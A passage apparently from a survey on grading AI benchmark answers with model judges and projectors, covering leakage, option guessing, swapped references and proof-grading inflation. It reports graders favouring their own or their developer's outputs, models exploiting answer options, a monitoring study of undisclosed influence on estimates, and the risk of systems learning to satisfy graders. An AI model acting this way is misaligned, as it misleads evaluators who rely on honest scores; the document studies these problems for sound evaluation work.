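Yan and colleagues compared a fixed rule with Phi-4 for all six subject models, including the two Qwen models mentioned earlier. On the mathematics problems, the rule checked whether the subject model's final answer contained a formula that a computer could run. The table compares the rule with Phi-4 on the same 100 problems.

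| Subject model | Correct with the rule | Formulas the rule couldn't read | Correct with Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30 | 47 | 42 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 59 | 33 | 74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48 | 40 | 70 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75 | 16 | 84 |
| Phi-4 | 91 | 0 | 91 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 95 | 0 | 95 |

Phi-4 improved a score only when the rule had failed to read some formulas, which suggests that it was recovering badly formatted answers. The lower accuracy of the recovered formulas also supports this. Phi-4 made all 40 of Qwen2.5-7B's unreadable formulas readable, and the score rose by 22, so about 55% of them were correct, compared with 80% of the formulas the rule could already read. For Gemma, the equivalent figures are 45% and 88%.

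If Phi-4 had been writing its own formulas, about 91% of them should have been right, as when it was the subject model. We would expect the lower figures if weak models' untidy answers are also wrong more often. This calculation assumes that Phi-4 left the marks on the readable formulas unchanged. Phi-4 could still have corrected a few formulas while only tidying most of them.

The GPQA comparison is less informative. The rule chose the option that shared the most word sequences with the trace. Phi-4's traces scored 34.3% with this rule and 51.5% with Phi-4 as the projector. The rule had failed to read only 1.5% of the traces, so recovering unreadable answers can't explain the 17.2-point difference. Better reading probably explains much of it, since a word-matching rule doesn't treat 0.004 and 4 × 10⁻³ as the same number, but the projector could also have repaired some of the traces. Gemma's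 score was one point higher with the rule.

### Guessing what the evaluator has hidden

A useful reasoning trace almost always reveals something about the question. Gemma's equation for Angela's problem gives the central relationship between the two ages, so a reader can work out most of the original problem from it. Forbidding the subject model to repeat the question doesn't prevent this. A stricter evaluator could remove any sentence that restates the question, but it might also remove part of the reasoning.

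Models can also sometimes choose the right answer from the options alone. *Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) tested four language models on three benchmarks, showing them the options without the questions. In 11 of the 12 pairs of model and benchmark, the model did significantly better than a baseline that always chose the most common letter. Llama-2 70B scored 58.5% on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text. The researchers found no evidence that the models had memorised the answers.

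Some models inferred the hidden question. When Llama-2 guessed a question from the ARC answer options and answered it with the correct option, its guess matched the meaning of the original in 42% of the 43 cases that the researchers could assess. A projector may therefore be able to infer a hidden question even if the trace doesn't reveal it.

Newer models are better at answering multiple-choice questions without seeing the question. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) tested 12 models this way, and all of them scored well above chance. GPT-5 answered 55.7% of ARC questions correctly. In the ARC traces where a model tried to guess the hidden question, its guess matched the original 83% of the time when it chose the right option, but only 9% of the time when it chose a wrong one.

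They argue that such successes can involve real skill, since the model may recall relevant facts or rule out false statements. That is a reasonable defence of a subject model, but the same skill in a projector causes leakage, because the score is supposed to measure the subject model.

Other successes rely on shallow clues. One question is what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the car engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers changed the engine to a gas stove, Gemini wrongly chose the glass bottle.

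These results suggest that a forced choice can inflate a score more than random guessing would. Suppose 10% of a subject model's ARC responses support none of the four options. A projector that guessed at random would add 2.5 points to the score, but one that guessed as well as GPT-5 would add about 5.6. The real effect may be smaller, because GPT-5's prompt encouraged it to use any strategy, while Yan and colleagues told their projectors not to solve the question.

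The risk also varies between benchmarks. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained the small model Qwen3-4B to choose the correct option without seeing the question. It scored 39% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge with four options per question, and 41% on the harder MMLU-Pro, which has ten options, so random guessing would score 10%. Without this training, it scored 23% on MMLU-Pro. GPQA's design includes explicit measures against such shortcuts, so Yan and colleagues' GPQA scores are probably less exposed to option guessing than their ARC scores.

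### Limiting how much the projector can reason

A projector has more chance to use clues in the options if it reasons about them before choosing. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks and varied when the models saw the options. Models above roughly 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning than when they gave free-text answers.

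Reasoning models got some questions right only when they were given the options. In about 23% of these cases, they worked out an approximate answer and picked the closest option. In most cases, the options helped in some other way.

Raman and colleagues also tested a two-stage format similar to cascaded disclosure. The model reasons about the question without the options, then sees them and must reply with a single letter. It can still use its own knowledge to pick the letter, but it has no space to work through each option. They conclude that multiple-choice tests remain a good guide to how models perform without options, as long as the models reason only before seeing the options.

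Yan and colleagues' projector, by contrast, has a prompt that requires it to compare every option with the trace in detail before making its final choice. This makes the choice easier to audit and probably helps when the trace and the options use different units or notation. But it also gives the projector space to solve the question itself. Evaluators could run the projector both ways on the same traces and check the questions on which the two choices differ.

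Some reasoning models always write out their reasoning first, so they can't be limited to a single-letter reply. Raman and colleagues could switch this off in the Qwen3 models, but they had to allow reasoning in the second stage for others, and they warn that such models can still exploit the options there. Their format also differs from cascaded disclosure because the same model handles both stages and can still see the question in the second. It therefore tests how much reasoning over the options adds, but not the effect of hiding the question.

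Evaluators should also be careful about using a projector's wrong choices to diagnose a subject model's mistakes. The 2026 conference version of *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* reports that the wrong option a model chooses is often misleading about the mistake it made. A projector that must choose an option can add further error, because it may pick a wrong one only because no other option is closer to the subject model's answer.

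### Adding a "none of these" option

A projector that can reject all the options no longer has to guess, but the design of the rejection option matters. Yan and colleagues replaced the correct answer to every GPQA Diamond question with "None of the other choices". With Phi-4 as projector, the gap between subject models fell from 19.7 to 8.6 points, which they attribute to the questions becoming harder.

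However, the three weakest models did better on the supposedly harder questions. Llama gained 4.5 points, Gemma 5.6 and Qwen2.5-7B 6.6, while Phi-4 lost 5.6. This is probably because "None" was always the correct choice. If a subject model reached a wrong conclusion that matched none of the remaining options, a projector that faithfully reported the mismatch chose "None", and the wrong answer was marked correct. A response with no relevant content could be marked correct in the same way.

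Raman and colleagues avoided this problem by making "None" correct only part of the time. On four-option questions, "None" replaced the correct answer in a quarter of cases and a wrong answer in the rest, so always choosing it would score 25%. When DeepSeek R1 70B chose "None" after reasoning, it was right 85% of the time, but it chose "None" in only 58% of the cases where that was correct.

The balanced design is still vulnerable to guessing. Given only the options, the reasoning models chose "None" 55.8% of the time, often because they treated it as a trick question. For a projector, the separate "none supported" reply suggested earlier is safer because it is never marked correct. It means that the subject model didn't give a usable answer, whereas "None of these" is a possible answer to the question.

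### Making questions complete without their options

Specifying what the answer should be could repair the atom question. For example, it could ask for the term for atoms of one element with different numbers of neutrons. This version is answerable without options, but it is a different question. Chandak and colleagues recommend rewriting or removing questions that don't lead to a unique answer.

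Yan and colleagues rewrote the GPQA Diamond questions by hand so that each made sense on its own. With Phi-4 as projector, the six models' scores changed by −5.6 to +3.5 points, with an average change of −0.3. They conclude that evaluators can use the original questions. That seems fair for the average score on GPQA, but one model's 5.6-point drop is large enough to alter a comparison. They did not repeat the test on ARC, where the atom question comes from.

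Other benchmarks contain many questions that depend on their answer options. Raman and colleagues removed questions that contained phrases such as "Which of the following" or ended in an incomplete sentence. This left 7,130 of MMLU-Pro's 12,032 questions (59%) and 63% of a collection drawn from seven other benchmarks. They note that they probably discarded some usable questions too. An evaluator who filters a benchmark this heavily should also rerun the standard test on the remaining questions, so that the two scores cover the same material.

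### Trying new values in a formula

Rewritten mathematics problems allow a check that ordinary answers don't. Yan and colleagues used one set of values for each template, taken from the original problem. A wrong formula can happen to give the right result for those values. In Angela's problem, the multiplier is one less than the number of years, so a model could mistakenly write

*age1* × (*years* − 1) − *years*.

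With the original values, this gives 14 × 3 − 4 = 38, which is correct. If Brett is instead 10 and Angela will be twice his current age in five years, the correct formula gives 2 × 10 − 5 = 15, but the mistaken one gives 10 × 4 − 5 = 35.

Testing each formula with several sets of values takes very little compute, because neither language model has to run again. It also catches a projector that has memorised the benchmark and writes code that always returns 38. But it can't catch a projector that has repaired the subject model's formula, because the repaired formula gives correct results for any values. Detecting such repairs still requires comparing the code with the formula in the response.

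### Hiding the numbers from a judge

Evaluators can also remove information from the trace itself, as Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) did in *Value Leakage*, a study of whether language models' values influence their answers. In one experiment, they asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The prompt mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold. The researchers wanted to know whether the models admitted in their reasoning that the bet had influenced them.

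The researchers used another language model to judge whether the reasoning disclosed the influence, but first replaced every number in the reasoning with X. With the numbers visible, the judge could have inferred the influence from estimates drifting towards the threshold, when it was meant to report only what the subject model had disclosed. A summariser or judge creates the same problem when it fills in a step that the subject model never stated.

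Betley and colleagues used the same technique in a harder test, in which a monitoring model had to detect whether the bet had influenced an estimate. They gave the monitor the original question and the threshold and hid only the numbers in the trace, so it had to rely on the trace's wording and couldn't just check which side of the threshold the estimate fell on. The monitor rarely raised a false alarm, and its results broadly matched the judge's. Recent Claude and Kimi models were among the hardest to monitor.

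In Angela's problem, this would turn "3 × 14 = 42, and 42 − 4 = 36" into "X × X = X, and X − X = X". A judge could see that the subject model multiplied and then subtracted, but could not correct 36 to 38 or mark the method down for the arithmetic error. It also could not tell whether the model had multiplied the right quantities, so the trace would need labels such as "Brett's age" for the judge to assess the method. A program could check the final number separately, using the original text.

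## Graders that are given the correct answer

Instead of hiding information from a grader, evaluators can show it the reference answer. They often assume that this makes the grader's own ability irrelevant. The argument has four premises:

1. The reference is right, and it covers every answer that deserves credit.
2. A judge with such a reference only has to compare it with the subject model's answer.
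3. Comparing takes much less ability than solving the problem.
4. The judge bases its verdict on that comparison.

If all four hold, the judge's knowledge of the topic shouldn't affect the score. They clearly can hold on Angela's problem. When the reference answer is 38 and the response gives 36, a judge can mark the response wrong without doing any arithmetic.

There is good evidence that comparing a short answer with a reference is easy. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes MathArena, a platform that tests models on mathematics from recent research papers. MathArena originally checked final answers with a program that recognised equivalent formulas, but the program needed more manual help as the questions got harder. In August 2026, the team replaced it with a language model that compares the final answer with the reference. On responses to all earlier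 versions of the benchmark, the model's verdict was correct 99.65% of the time.

### Replacing the reference with a wrong answer

A judge that already knew the answers could reach the same verdicts without the reference, so a high success rate doesn't show that the judge used it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) checked whether judges used the reference by replacing it with a wrong answer. They tested 13 judges on factual questions from four datasets, with about 1,000 questions from three of them and about 450 from the fourth.

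One question is who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*. The original reference is Shere Khan, and the swapped one is Bing Russell, an American actor. A language model wrote two sentences, one giving each answer, and the judges marked both against each reference. When the reference is Bing Russell, the judge should accept "Bing Russell" and reject "Shere Khan", even though Shere Khan is the true answer.

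The table shows how often four judges gave the required verdict on SciQ, a set of science questions, when the reference answer was replaced with a random one of the same type.

| Reference | Answer | Required verdict | GPT-4o | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-30B, thinking version | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | Correct | 96.3% | 99.9% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Original | Swapped | Incorrect | 97.6% | 97.4% | 98.6% | 95.2% |
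| Swapped | Original | Incorrect | 85.5% | 83.9% | 74.6% | 91.8% |
| Swapped | Swapped | Correct | 14.0% | 14.7% | 94.4% | 98.8% |

In Lee and colleagues' overall results, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% with the original references to 49.8% with the swapped ones. GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Qwen3-30B dropped from 98.6% to 49.3%, while the version trained to reason before answering dropped from 99.0% to 85.2%. (These overall figures differ slightly from the averages of the rows above for some judges.)

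A judge that rejected every answer would be about 50% accurate, and GPT-4o came close to doing so. It usually rejected the true answer because it didn't match the reference, and it usually rejected the matching answer too. It seems to have required an answer both to match the reference and to agree with what it had learned in training, which is impossible when the reference is wrong. The thinking version of Qwen accepted nearly all the matching answers, but it made the opposite mistake more often, accepting the true answer about a quarter of the time even though it didn't match the reference.

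Several other results suggest that the judges' own knowledge causes the drop in accuracy. When Lee and colleagues replaced the reference with the judge's own answer to the question, the drop almost disappeared, even though that answer also differed from the original reference. The judges could therefore follow an altered reference if they agreed with it. They did worse when the swapped reference was a famous person than when it was an obscure one. They did better on facts that change quickly, about which a model probably has weaker beliefs.

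Larger models were not reliably better. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 96.0% to 36.2% on SciQ, and Qwen2.5-72B from 92.7% to 35.1%.

### What the swapped references mean for real scores

Ordinary validation uses correct references, so it can't detect whether a judge is ignoring them. A judge that could answer 97% of the questions correctly on its own would do very well in validation even if it ignored the references. Evaluators can test for this by substituting wrong references on a small sample of their own questions and checking whether the grades change accordingly.

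The judges' main error in the experiment was to reject answers they should have accepted, which lowers scores. Both candidate answers stated their conclusion in full, so the judge had nothing to add and the error isn't leakage. This problem could inflate a score only if the reference were correct and the judge and the subject model shared a mistaken belief. The test with the judges' own answers included such cases, but we can't tell from the small difference in accuracy how often judges accepted a shared mistake.

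Random swaps also exaggerate the practical danger, since few benchmarks contain errors as implausible as listing an actor as the enemy in *The Jungle Book*. Lee and colleagues ran a second version with plausible wrong answers, which are closer to real errors. GPT-4o's accuracy on SciQ then fell from 99.1% to 77.1%, and GPT-5's from 99.4% to 98.1%. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy hardly changed on PopQA, which mostly asks about people.

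Better instructions helped only a little. When Lee and colleagues told GPT-4o that the reference might differ from its own knowledge and that it must use only the reference, the drop on SciQ with random swaps shrank from 48.7 to 34.1 percentage points. Asking GPT-4o to explain its reasoning first increased the drop to 66.2 points. The researchers read 50 cases in which the explanation had changed a right verdict to a wrong one, and GPT-4o explicitly overrode the reference in all of them. In the question about Mowgli's enemy, it wrote that the reference was incorrect and then marked the matching answer wrong.

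The judges' behaviour can reasonably be defended, since a person marking an exam would also object to an answer key that named Bing Russell, and most evaluators would want to be told. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their swapped pairs look implausible, but argue that the instructions define correctness by the reference. To accommodate both views, evaluators could let the judge flag a suspicious reference in a separate field that doesn't affect the mark.

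Another option is to hide the question from the judge. If it sees only that the model's answer and the reference answer are both "Bing Russell", it is unlikely to mark the answer wrong. This works less well when the meaning of an answer depends on the question. The grading prompt that Lee and colleagues used, originally from OpenAI, accepts "Michelle" for "Michelle Obama" if the question asks for the name of Barack Obama's wife. Without the question, the judge couldn't tell whether the first name was enough.

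### How much a correct reference helps

A correct reference can help a weak grader a great deal. In *Graders should cheat*, Zhou, Arnold and colleagues (2025) use the term "privileged information" for material that the grader has and the subject models don't, such as a worked solution, a marking guideline for the question or a written description of an image. They wanted to know whether this information would let a model grade answers to problems that it can't solve.

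Their hardest test used 148 olympiad-style problems from the MathOdyssey benchmark. Human experts judged which solution was better in each of 136 pairs, or whether the two tied. Several language models then judged the same pairs, with and without the worked solution. The best of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached a rank correlation of 0.71 with the experts when given the worked solution, 0.37 higher than without it. Two smaller models, Gemma 2 27B and Gemini 1.5 Flash, did better with the worked solution than any model did without it.

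The results for the small models are more useful for preventing leakage, because a good reference answer could let evaluators replace a strong grader with a weak one. The earlier evidence that better solvers make better judges matters less if the judge no longer has to solve the problem.

The advantage over simpler methods was modest, though. A program that only checked whether each final answer was right reached a correlation of 0.60. With 136 pairs, the 95% confidence interval around 0.71 runs from roughly 0.6 to 0.8. The best grader, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had also written one of the two solutions in every pair, so it was partly judging its own work.

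Privileged information did not reduce self-preference. On Vibe-Eval, a set of 269 questions about images, Zhou and colleagues calculated the share of Gemini 1.5 Pro's mistakes that each of three simple biases could explain. With privileged information, the share fell from 73.3% to 63.6% for favouring longer answers and from 20.0% to 9.1% for favouring formatted ones, but rose from 43.3% to 45.5% for favouring its own answers.

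On RewardBench, a test of whether a model picks the better of two responses, guidelines raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy from 88.1% to 94.4%. They raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's from 82.1% to 88.0%, almost the same as the larger Pro model's accuracy without guidelines. These gains may be somewhat overstated because, for two of the four categories, a model wrote the guidelines after seeing 20 rated examples from each subset, and the graders then applied them to that whole subset.

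### References that leave out correct answers

An accurate reference can still cause grading errors if it omits other correct answers. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, examined 624 answers to open-ended factual questions. A judge that saw only the reference list accepted 5 wrong answers and rejected 66 correct ones, mostly because the list was incomplete. Together, these errors would make the measured accuracy 9.8 percentage points too low (61/624).

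They also studied 26 answers that a published dataset had marked wrong but that human annotators considered correct after looking up the facts. On a scale from 0 to 1, judges with only the references gave these answers average scores between 0.29 and 0.34, while judges with retrieved facts gave them between 0.65 and 0.78.

Feng and colleagues built a grader called FactForm around this difference. It accepts an answer that matches the reference. Otherwise, it consults a short note based on Wikipedia passages, which the system retrieves using only the question so that the answer can't influence the evidence. If the note doesn't settle whether the answer is correct, the judge may use its own knowledge. An answer it then rates as correct gets 0.75 instead of full credit, and one it rates as uncertain gets 0.5.

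They tested FactForm on 998 new answers and had people label 400 of them. The first two columns below are their results. The last two show how those rates would change the scores of two hypothetical subject models, assuming the rates are the same for both.

| Grader | Average mark for wrong answers | Average mark lost on correct answers | Change at 20% true accuracy | Change at 60% true accuracy |
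|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.010 | 0.821 | −15.6 points | −48.9 points |
| Judge with references only | 0.027 | 0.198 | −1.8 points | −10.8 points |
| FactForm | 0.073 | 0.082 | +4.2 points | −2.0 points |

FactForm made the smallest errors on average, but it is also the only grader here that inflates a weak model's score. It gives nearly three times as much credit to wrong answers as the judge with references only, and a weak model has more wrong answers. An evaluator who is mainly worried about inflation might prefer the stricter judge and accept that it will underrate strong models. Adding missing answers to the reference list would avoid this trade-off, but it would take more work by people who know the subject.

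### Marking a full argument

If an evaluation scores reasoning, a grader can't mark a proof just by comparing it with the reference solution, even a perfect one, because a problem can have many valid proofs and a proof can follow the reference closely but fail at one step. One grader prompt in *QED-Nano*'s collection describes the reference solution as "an anchor for sufficiency, not exclusivity", meaning that a proof like the reference is good enough but a different one may be too. *QEDBENCH* (2026), which compares model judges with experts on university-level proofs, has a marking scheme that allows unstated steps if a specialist would find them trivial. To apply such rules, a judge has to follow an unfamiliar argument and decide how hard the missing steps are, which takes much of the ability needed to write the proof.

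*RealMath-Eval*, mentioned earlier for its lenient judges, measured how well models grade with a reference solution. It contains 224 expert-marked scripts from real high-school exams, 16 for each of 14 problems on topics such as trigonometry and sequences. Four judge models received the problem, the script, and a reference solution with marks for each step. The researchers repeated the test on 224 solutions that language models had written in the style of students.

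| Judge | Same mark as experts, student scripts | Off by two or more, student scripts | Same mark, model-written | Off by two or more, model-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 26.3% | 57.8% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 28.7% | 67.6% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 41.1% | 51.6% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 48.7% | 37.4% | 43.4% |

A second person marked 50 of the student scripts without seeing the first marks, to see how much agreement was possible. The two gave the same mark 82% of the time and never differed by two or more points. With only 50 scripts, the true rate of such large differences could still be around 6%, but that is well below the rate for any of the judges.

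The last two columns matter most for evaluating language models. The judges did considerably better on model-written solutions than on student scripts, so the student results probably overstate the problem. But Gemini 3 Pro was still off by at least two marks on about one in eight model-written solutions.

The researchers examined 64 student scripts on which Gemini 3 Pro and the experts differed by two marks or more. In 26, the disagreement was about how heavily to penalise an error, and Gemini often gave partial credit for later steps that depended on a wrong result. Another 20 involved gaps in the logic that the experts penalised more heavily than Gemini did. The remaining 18 involved unusual presentation or skipped steps.

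One of those 18 is a clear case of leakage. The student was solving a triangle with sides *a*, *b* and *c*, and had found that angle *B* is 60° and that *a* + *c* = 6. The law of sines gave *b* = 3. The student then wrote only that, by the law of cosines, all three sides equal 3. The missing calculation is

9 = *a*² + *c*² − *ac* = (*a* + *c*)² − 3*ac* = 36 − 3*ac*,

so *ac* = 9, and two numbers with a sum of 6 and a product of 9 must both be 3. Gemini noted that the student hadn't written out this algebra, but argued that mentioning the law "implies this step was performed" and awarded 14 out of 14. The experts gave 9, because the script also failed to rule out an invalid choice of conditions or show that the triangle was unique. The judge had the marking scheme for all of this and still gave full marks.

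It didn't help to ask the judge to be charitable. One prompt told Gemini to continue incomplete reasoning in the direction the student was taking before scoring it, which is close to telling it to credit students with reasoning they didn't write. The share of scripts with scores off by two or more rose from 28.7% to 33.9%, or about 12 more scripts. A prompt that added a separate checking stage raised the share to 34.8%, so the first increase may not be specific to filling in gaps.

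### How model graders scored the 2025 USAMO

A striking case of graders giving proofs too much credit comes from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a contest with six proof problems worth seven points each. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) had 11 models attempt every problem four times, and two human experts independently marked each solution. The researchers then tried three models as graders, giving each the marking scheme, a verified solution and an example of a marked proof. The table shows average totals out of 42 for six of the 11 models.

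| Subject model | Human experts | Graded by o3-mini | Graded by Claude 3.7 | Graded by o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 12.6 | 18.4 | 15.2 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 19.6 | 19.3 | 13.8 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 21.3 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 23.8 | 18.8 | 7.1 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 19.3 | 21.0 | 12.8 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 19.5 | 17.1 | 11.1 |

When o3-mini graded its own proofs, it gave them almost 19 more points out of 42 than the experts did. Its mark was about 22 times theirs, partly because theirs was close to zero. Its grading errors also changed the ranking of the models, moving QwQ from near the bottom in the experts' ranking to first. Petrov and colleagues suggest that QwQ's simpler solutions were easier for the grader to follow.

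The grader's problem-solving ability can't explain this inflation, because o3-mini scored only 0.9 points when it attempted the problems itself and so could hardly have been substituting its own proofs. The researchers report that the graders often awarded points for incorrect or unjustified reasoning, which could be general leniency. The verified solution may also have contributed. Many of the proofs dismissed essential steps as trivial, and a grader that has the full solution can confirm that such a step is true and overlook that the proof never established it. The experiment didn't test the graders without the solution, so it can't separate these explanations.

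o4-mini was much closer to the experts, but it gave 41.3% more points to solutions from OpenAI, its own developer, after allowing for the experts' marks. Its near-perfect mark for DeepSeek-R1 therefore says little about how it would treat other models. o1-pro, an OpenAI model, received 12.8 points instead of 1.2 and overtook DeepSeek-R1.

### Proof graders in 2026

Newer graders are better, but they still give too many points. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* took correct solutions to the same six USAMO problems and inserted errors with known point deductions, producing 48 flawed proofs. Two human experts reached 0.76 on an agreement scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Every model stayed below 0.70 when given the reference solution and marking scheme, and none exceeded 0.53 without them.

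In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, three of four graders were too generous when they had the reference solution and marking scheme and their final mark was the most common one from 16 attempts. On the seven-point scale, Kimi-K2.5 gave 2.15 points too many on average, Qwen3.5-27B 1.81 and Gemini 3 Pro 1.38. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 0.62 too few. The proofs were altered versions of the reference solutions, so they should have been easier to compare with the reference than a model's own attempt.

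Graders sometimes gave higher marks when they had the reference material. In a separate test with reasoning switched off, a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model gave 0.63 points too many without the reference solution and marking scheme, and 3.23 too many with them. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model went from 3.40 points too few to 1.54 too many. The graders may have credited proofs with steps from the reference, but the evidence for this is weak. The researchers observed that small models often failed to follow the reference solution and produced made-up responses, which could also explain the higher marks. Training on marked examples reduced the excess to 0.27 and 0.77 points.

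The researchers got better results with a method in which the grader first writes a defence of every possible mark from 0 to 7. It then repeatedly rates how fair these defences are, making more attempts on the promising ones. Kimi's excess fell to 0.20 points and Gemini's to 0.34, but Qwen became too strict by almost a point.

Other proof graders look much more reliable. Luong and colleagues built one whose average marks for 14 public models had a correlation of 0.96 with expert marks on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones. Across 170 internal models, the correlation on the advanced problems was 0.87. But correlation can be high even when marks are inflated in a regular pattern. In the substitution formula given earlier, the observed score is a straight-line function of the true score, so a grader that replaced a fifth of all answers with its own would still have a correlation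 of exactly 1. Luong and colleagues recommend using the grader alongside human checks if individual marks matter.

*Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026), which describes a system for solving olympiad problems, followed that advice. The paper used the same automatic grader for most of its results, and had medallists and mathematicians blindly mark one full run for each of two models. The human and automatic marks were highly consistent. The paper recommends treating any divergence between them as a possible sign that the system has learned to satisfy the grader instead of proving the theorem.

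Some evaluators still use human graders. The First Proof project paid experts to mark models' solutions to problems from research mathematicians, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician on the team, called the work "kind of a painful, thankless task".

### Choosing tasks that are easier to mark

Evaluators can avoid marking proofs by choosing tasks with a more decisive reference answer. Dekoninck and colleagues ask models to prove claims that recent research has shown to be false. Any claimed proof must be wrong, so without checking the mathematics, the judge can decide whether the response claims a proof, changes the statement without saying so, admits failure or points out that the claim is false. The judge agreed with a person on 95 of 100 responses, and three of the five disagreements turned out to be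 the person's mistakes.

This measures honesty more than mathematical ability. A model that always gave up would score 66.7%, higher than any open-weight model in the comparison.

To test proof-writing, the researchers require proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. No language model marks the proofs, so leakage is impossible. However, the score also depends on how well a model writes Lean, and the researchers could include only results that someone can reasonably formalise. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 91.5% of the September 2026 final-answer questions correctly but produced valid Lean proofs for only 35.8% of that month's theorems. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower on the final answers (82.1%) but higher on the Lean proofs (47.2%). The researchers suggest that its stronger coding may explain the difference.

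## Testing whether the grading step is reliable

Few benchmarks can be marked by a proof checker, so most evaluators have to test how far they can trust a grading model. A grading step is consistent if it gives the same response the same mark every time. Neither consistency nor agreement with subject experts guarantees that the step is free from leakage.

A grader can pass one of these tests and fail another. A grader that re-solves every problem and records its own answer would be almost perfectly consistent on problems as easy as Angela's. If the subject model also solves 95% of them, the grader would agree with experts about 95% of the time, but it would give the same score to a model that wrote nothing. A program that looks only for four hash signs is perfectly consistent and cannot leak its own answers into the grades, but it rejects many answers that experts would accept.

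### Consistency

Evaluators can test consistency directly by grading the same responses twice and counting the marks that change. Some also use statistics from educational testing, which are easier to misread. One is the Kuder–Richardson coefficient (KR-20), which has a maximum of 1 and is high when answers that satisfy one checklist item tend to satisfy the others.

In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) assembled 210 short answers to 15 science questions, each with a checklist of ten claims. Zhu included a random selection of the claims in each answer and replaced about two-thirds of the omitted claims with similar sentences that made different claims, so the correct verdict on every claim was known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged whether each claim was present, and gave readable verdicts for 180 of the answers.

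Haiku got 4.72% of the verdicts wrong, but an error-free grader would have looked no more reliable: Haiku's verdicts had a KR-20 of 0.5223, and the correct verdicts had a KR-20 of 0.5231. In simulations with the same error rate, the average KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers varied in quality, so the coefficient mostly reflects the set of answers. Zhu recommends also calculating any such statistic on the correct verdicts, to show what an error-free grader would get.

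### Responses known to be correct

Each GPQA question comes with an explanation by the expert who wrote the question. Yan and colleagues gave these explanations to their graders in place of a subject model's trace. Because every explanation is correct, a projector should always pick the right option and a judge should always accept. The table shows how often they did so on GPQA Main, next to each model's accuracy when it answered the questions itself.

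| Grading model | Own accuracy | As projector | As judge with the reference answer | As judge without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.7% | 95.8% | 65.6% | 25.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 32.4% | 95.5% | 95.3% | 60.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.0% | 97.8% | 70.1% | 45.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 38.2% | 99.1% | 92.4% | 39.1% |
| Phi-4 | 52.9% | 98.2% | 97.3% | 83.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 43.1% | 99.3% | 93.1% | 65.8% |

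The projectors did at least as well as the judges with every model, but they had an easier task. A projector had to choose one of four options, so it could not reject a sound explanation. The judges could, and they were prompted to check that the reasoning was complete and its assumptions justified. A correct but short note from an expert may fail that standard.

This test measures only sensitivity, so a judge that accepted everything would score 100%. A projector could also pass by solving the questions itself, but that can't explain these results, because the best of the six models answered only 52.9% of the questions correctly. If Llama substituted its own answer on a random share of the questions and read the other explanations perfectly, that share was at most about 5.6%, because a larger one would have reduced its score below the 95.8% it achieved.

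That limit applies only to clear, correct text, which gives a grader little reason to intervene. The test would also be less informative on an easier benchmark. Phi-4 answers 95.7% of ARC-Challenge questions correctly, so if it could see the questions, it could score about as well as the projector column without reading any explanations.

### Responses known to be wrong

To measure specificity, evaluators need responses with known errors. Zhu's answers also work for this, because each one omits some of the claims on its checklist. Haiku accepted 10.4% of the missing claims and rejected 0.1% of those present, so on average it credited each answer with about half a claim too many out of ten. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so rewriting those items might remove much of the problem.

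Haiku could have given this undeserved credit by misreading a similar sentence or by supplying a claim the answer never made. Zhu filled some gaps with a similar sentence and left others empty. Comparing how often Haiku gave undeserved credit in each case would help separate the two explanations, because an empty gap contains no sentence to misread.

*Eval-Pair Matrix* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) describes a way to produce wrong answers that read like ordinary responses. Selvam and Ghosh changed one fact in each source passage, for example changing a rise in basketball attendance from 48% to 35%. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered questions using the altered passages. The same three models then judged every answer against the original passages, without being told what had changed.

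When an answer repeated the false claim, the judges flagged an error in 84.6% of 1,212 verdicts. They missed about 15% of these errors even though the passages they were given contradicted the answer. They flagged no errors in the 42 verdicts on answers that gave the original fact.

### Null tests of judges

For judges that compare two responses instead of marking one, a null test can be a pair of responses that don't differ. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, showed judges two identical answers and counted how often they preferred one. Unlike the null traces described earlier, these answers can be full and correct. The paper's title refers to the small current that a light sensor produces in complete darkness.

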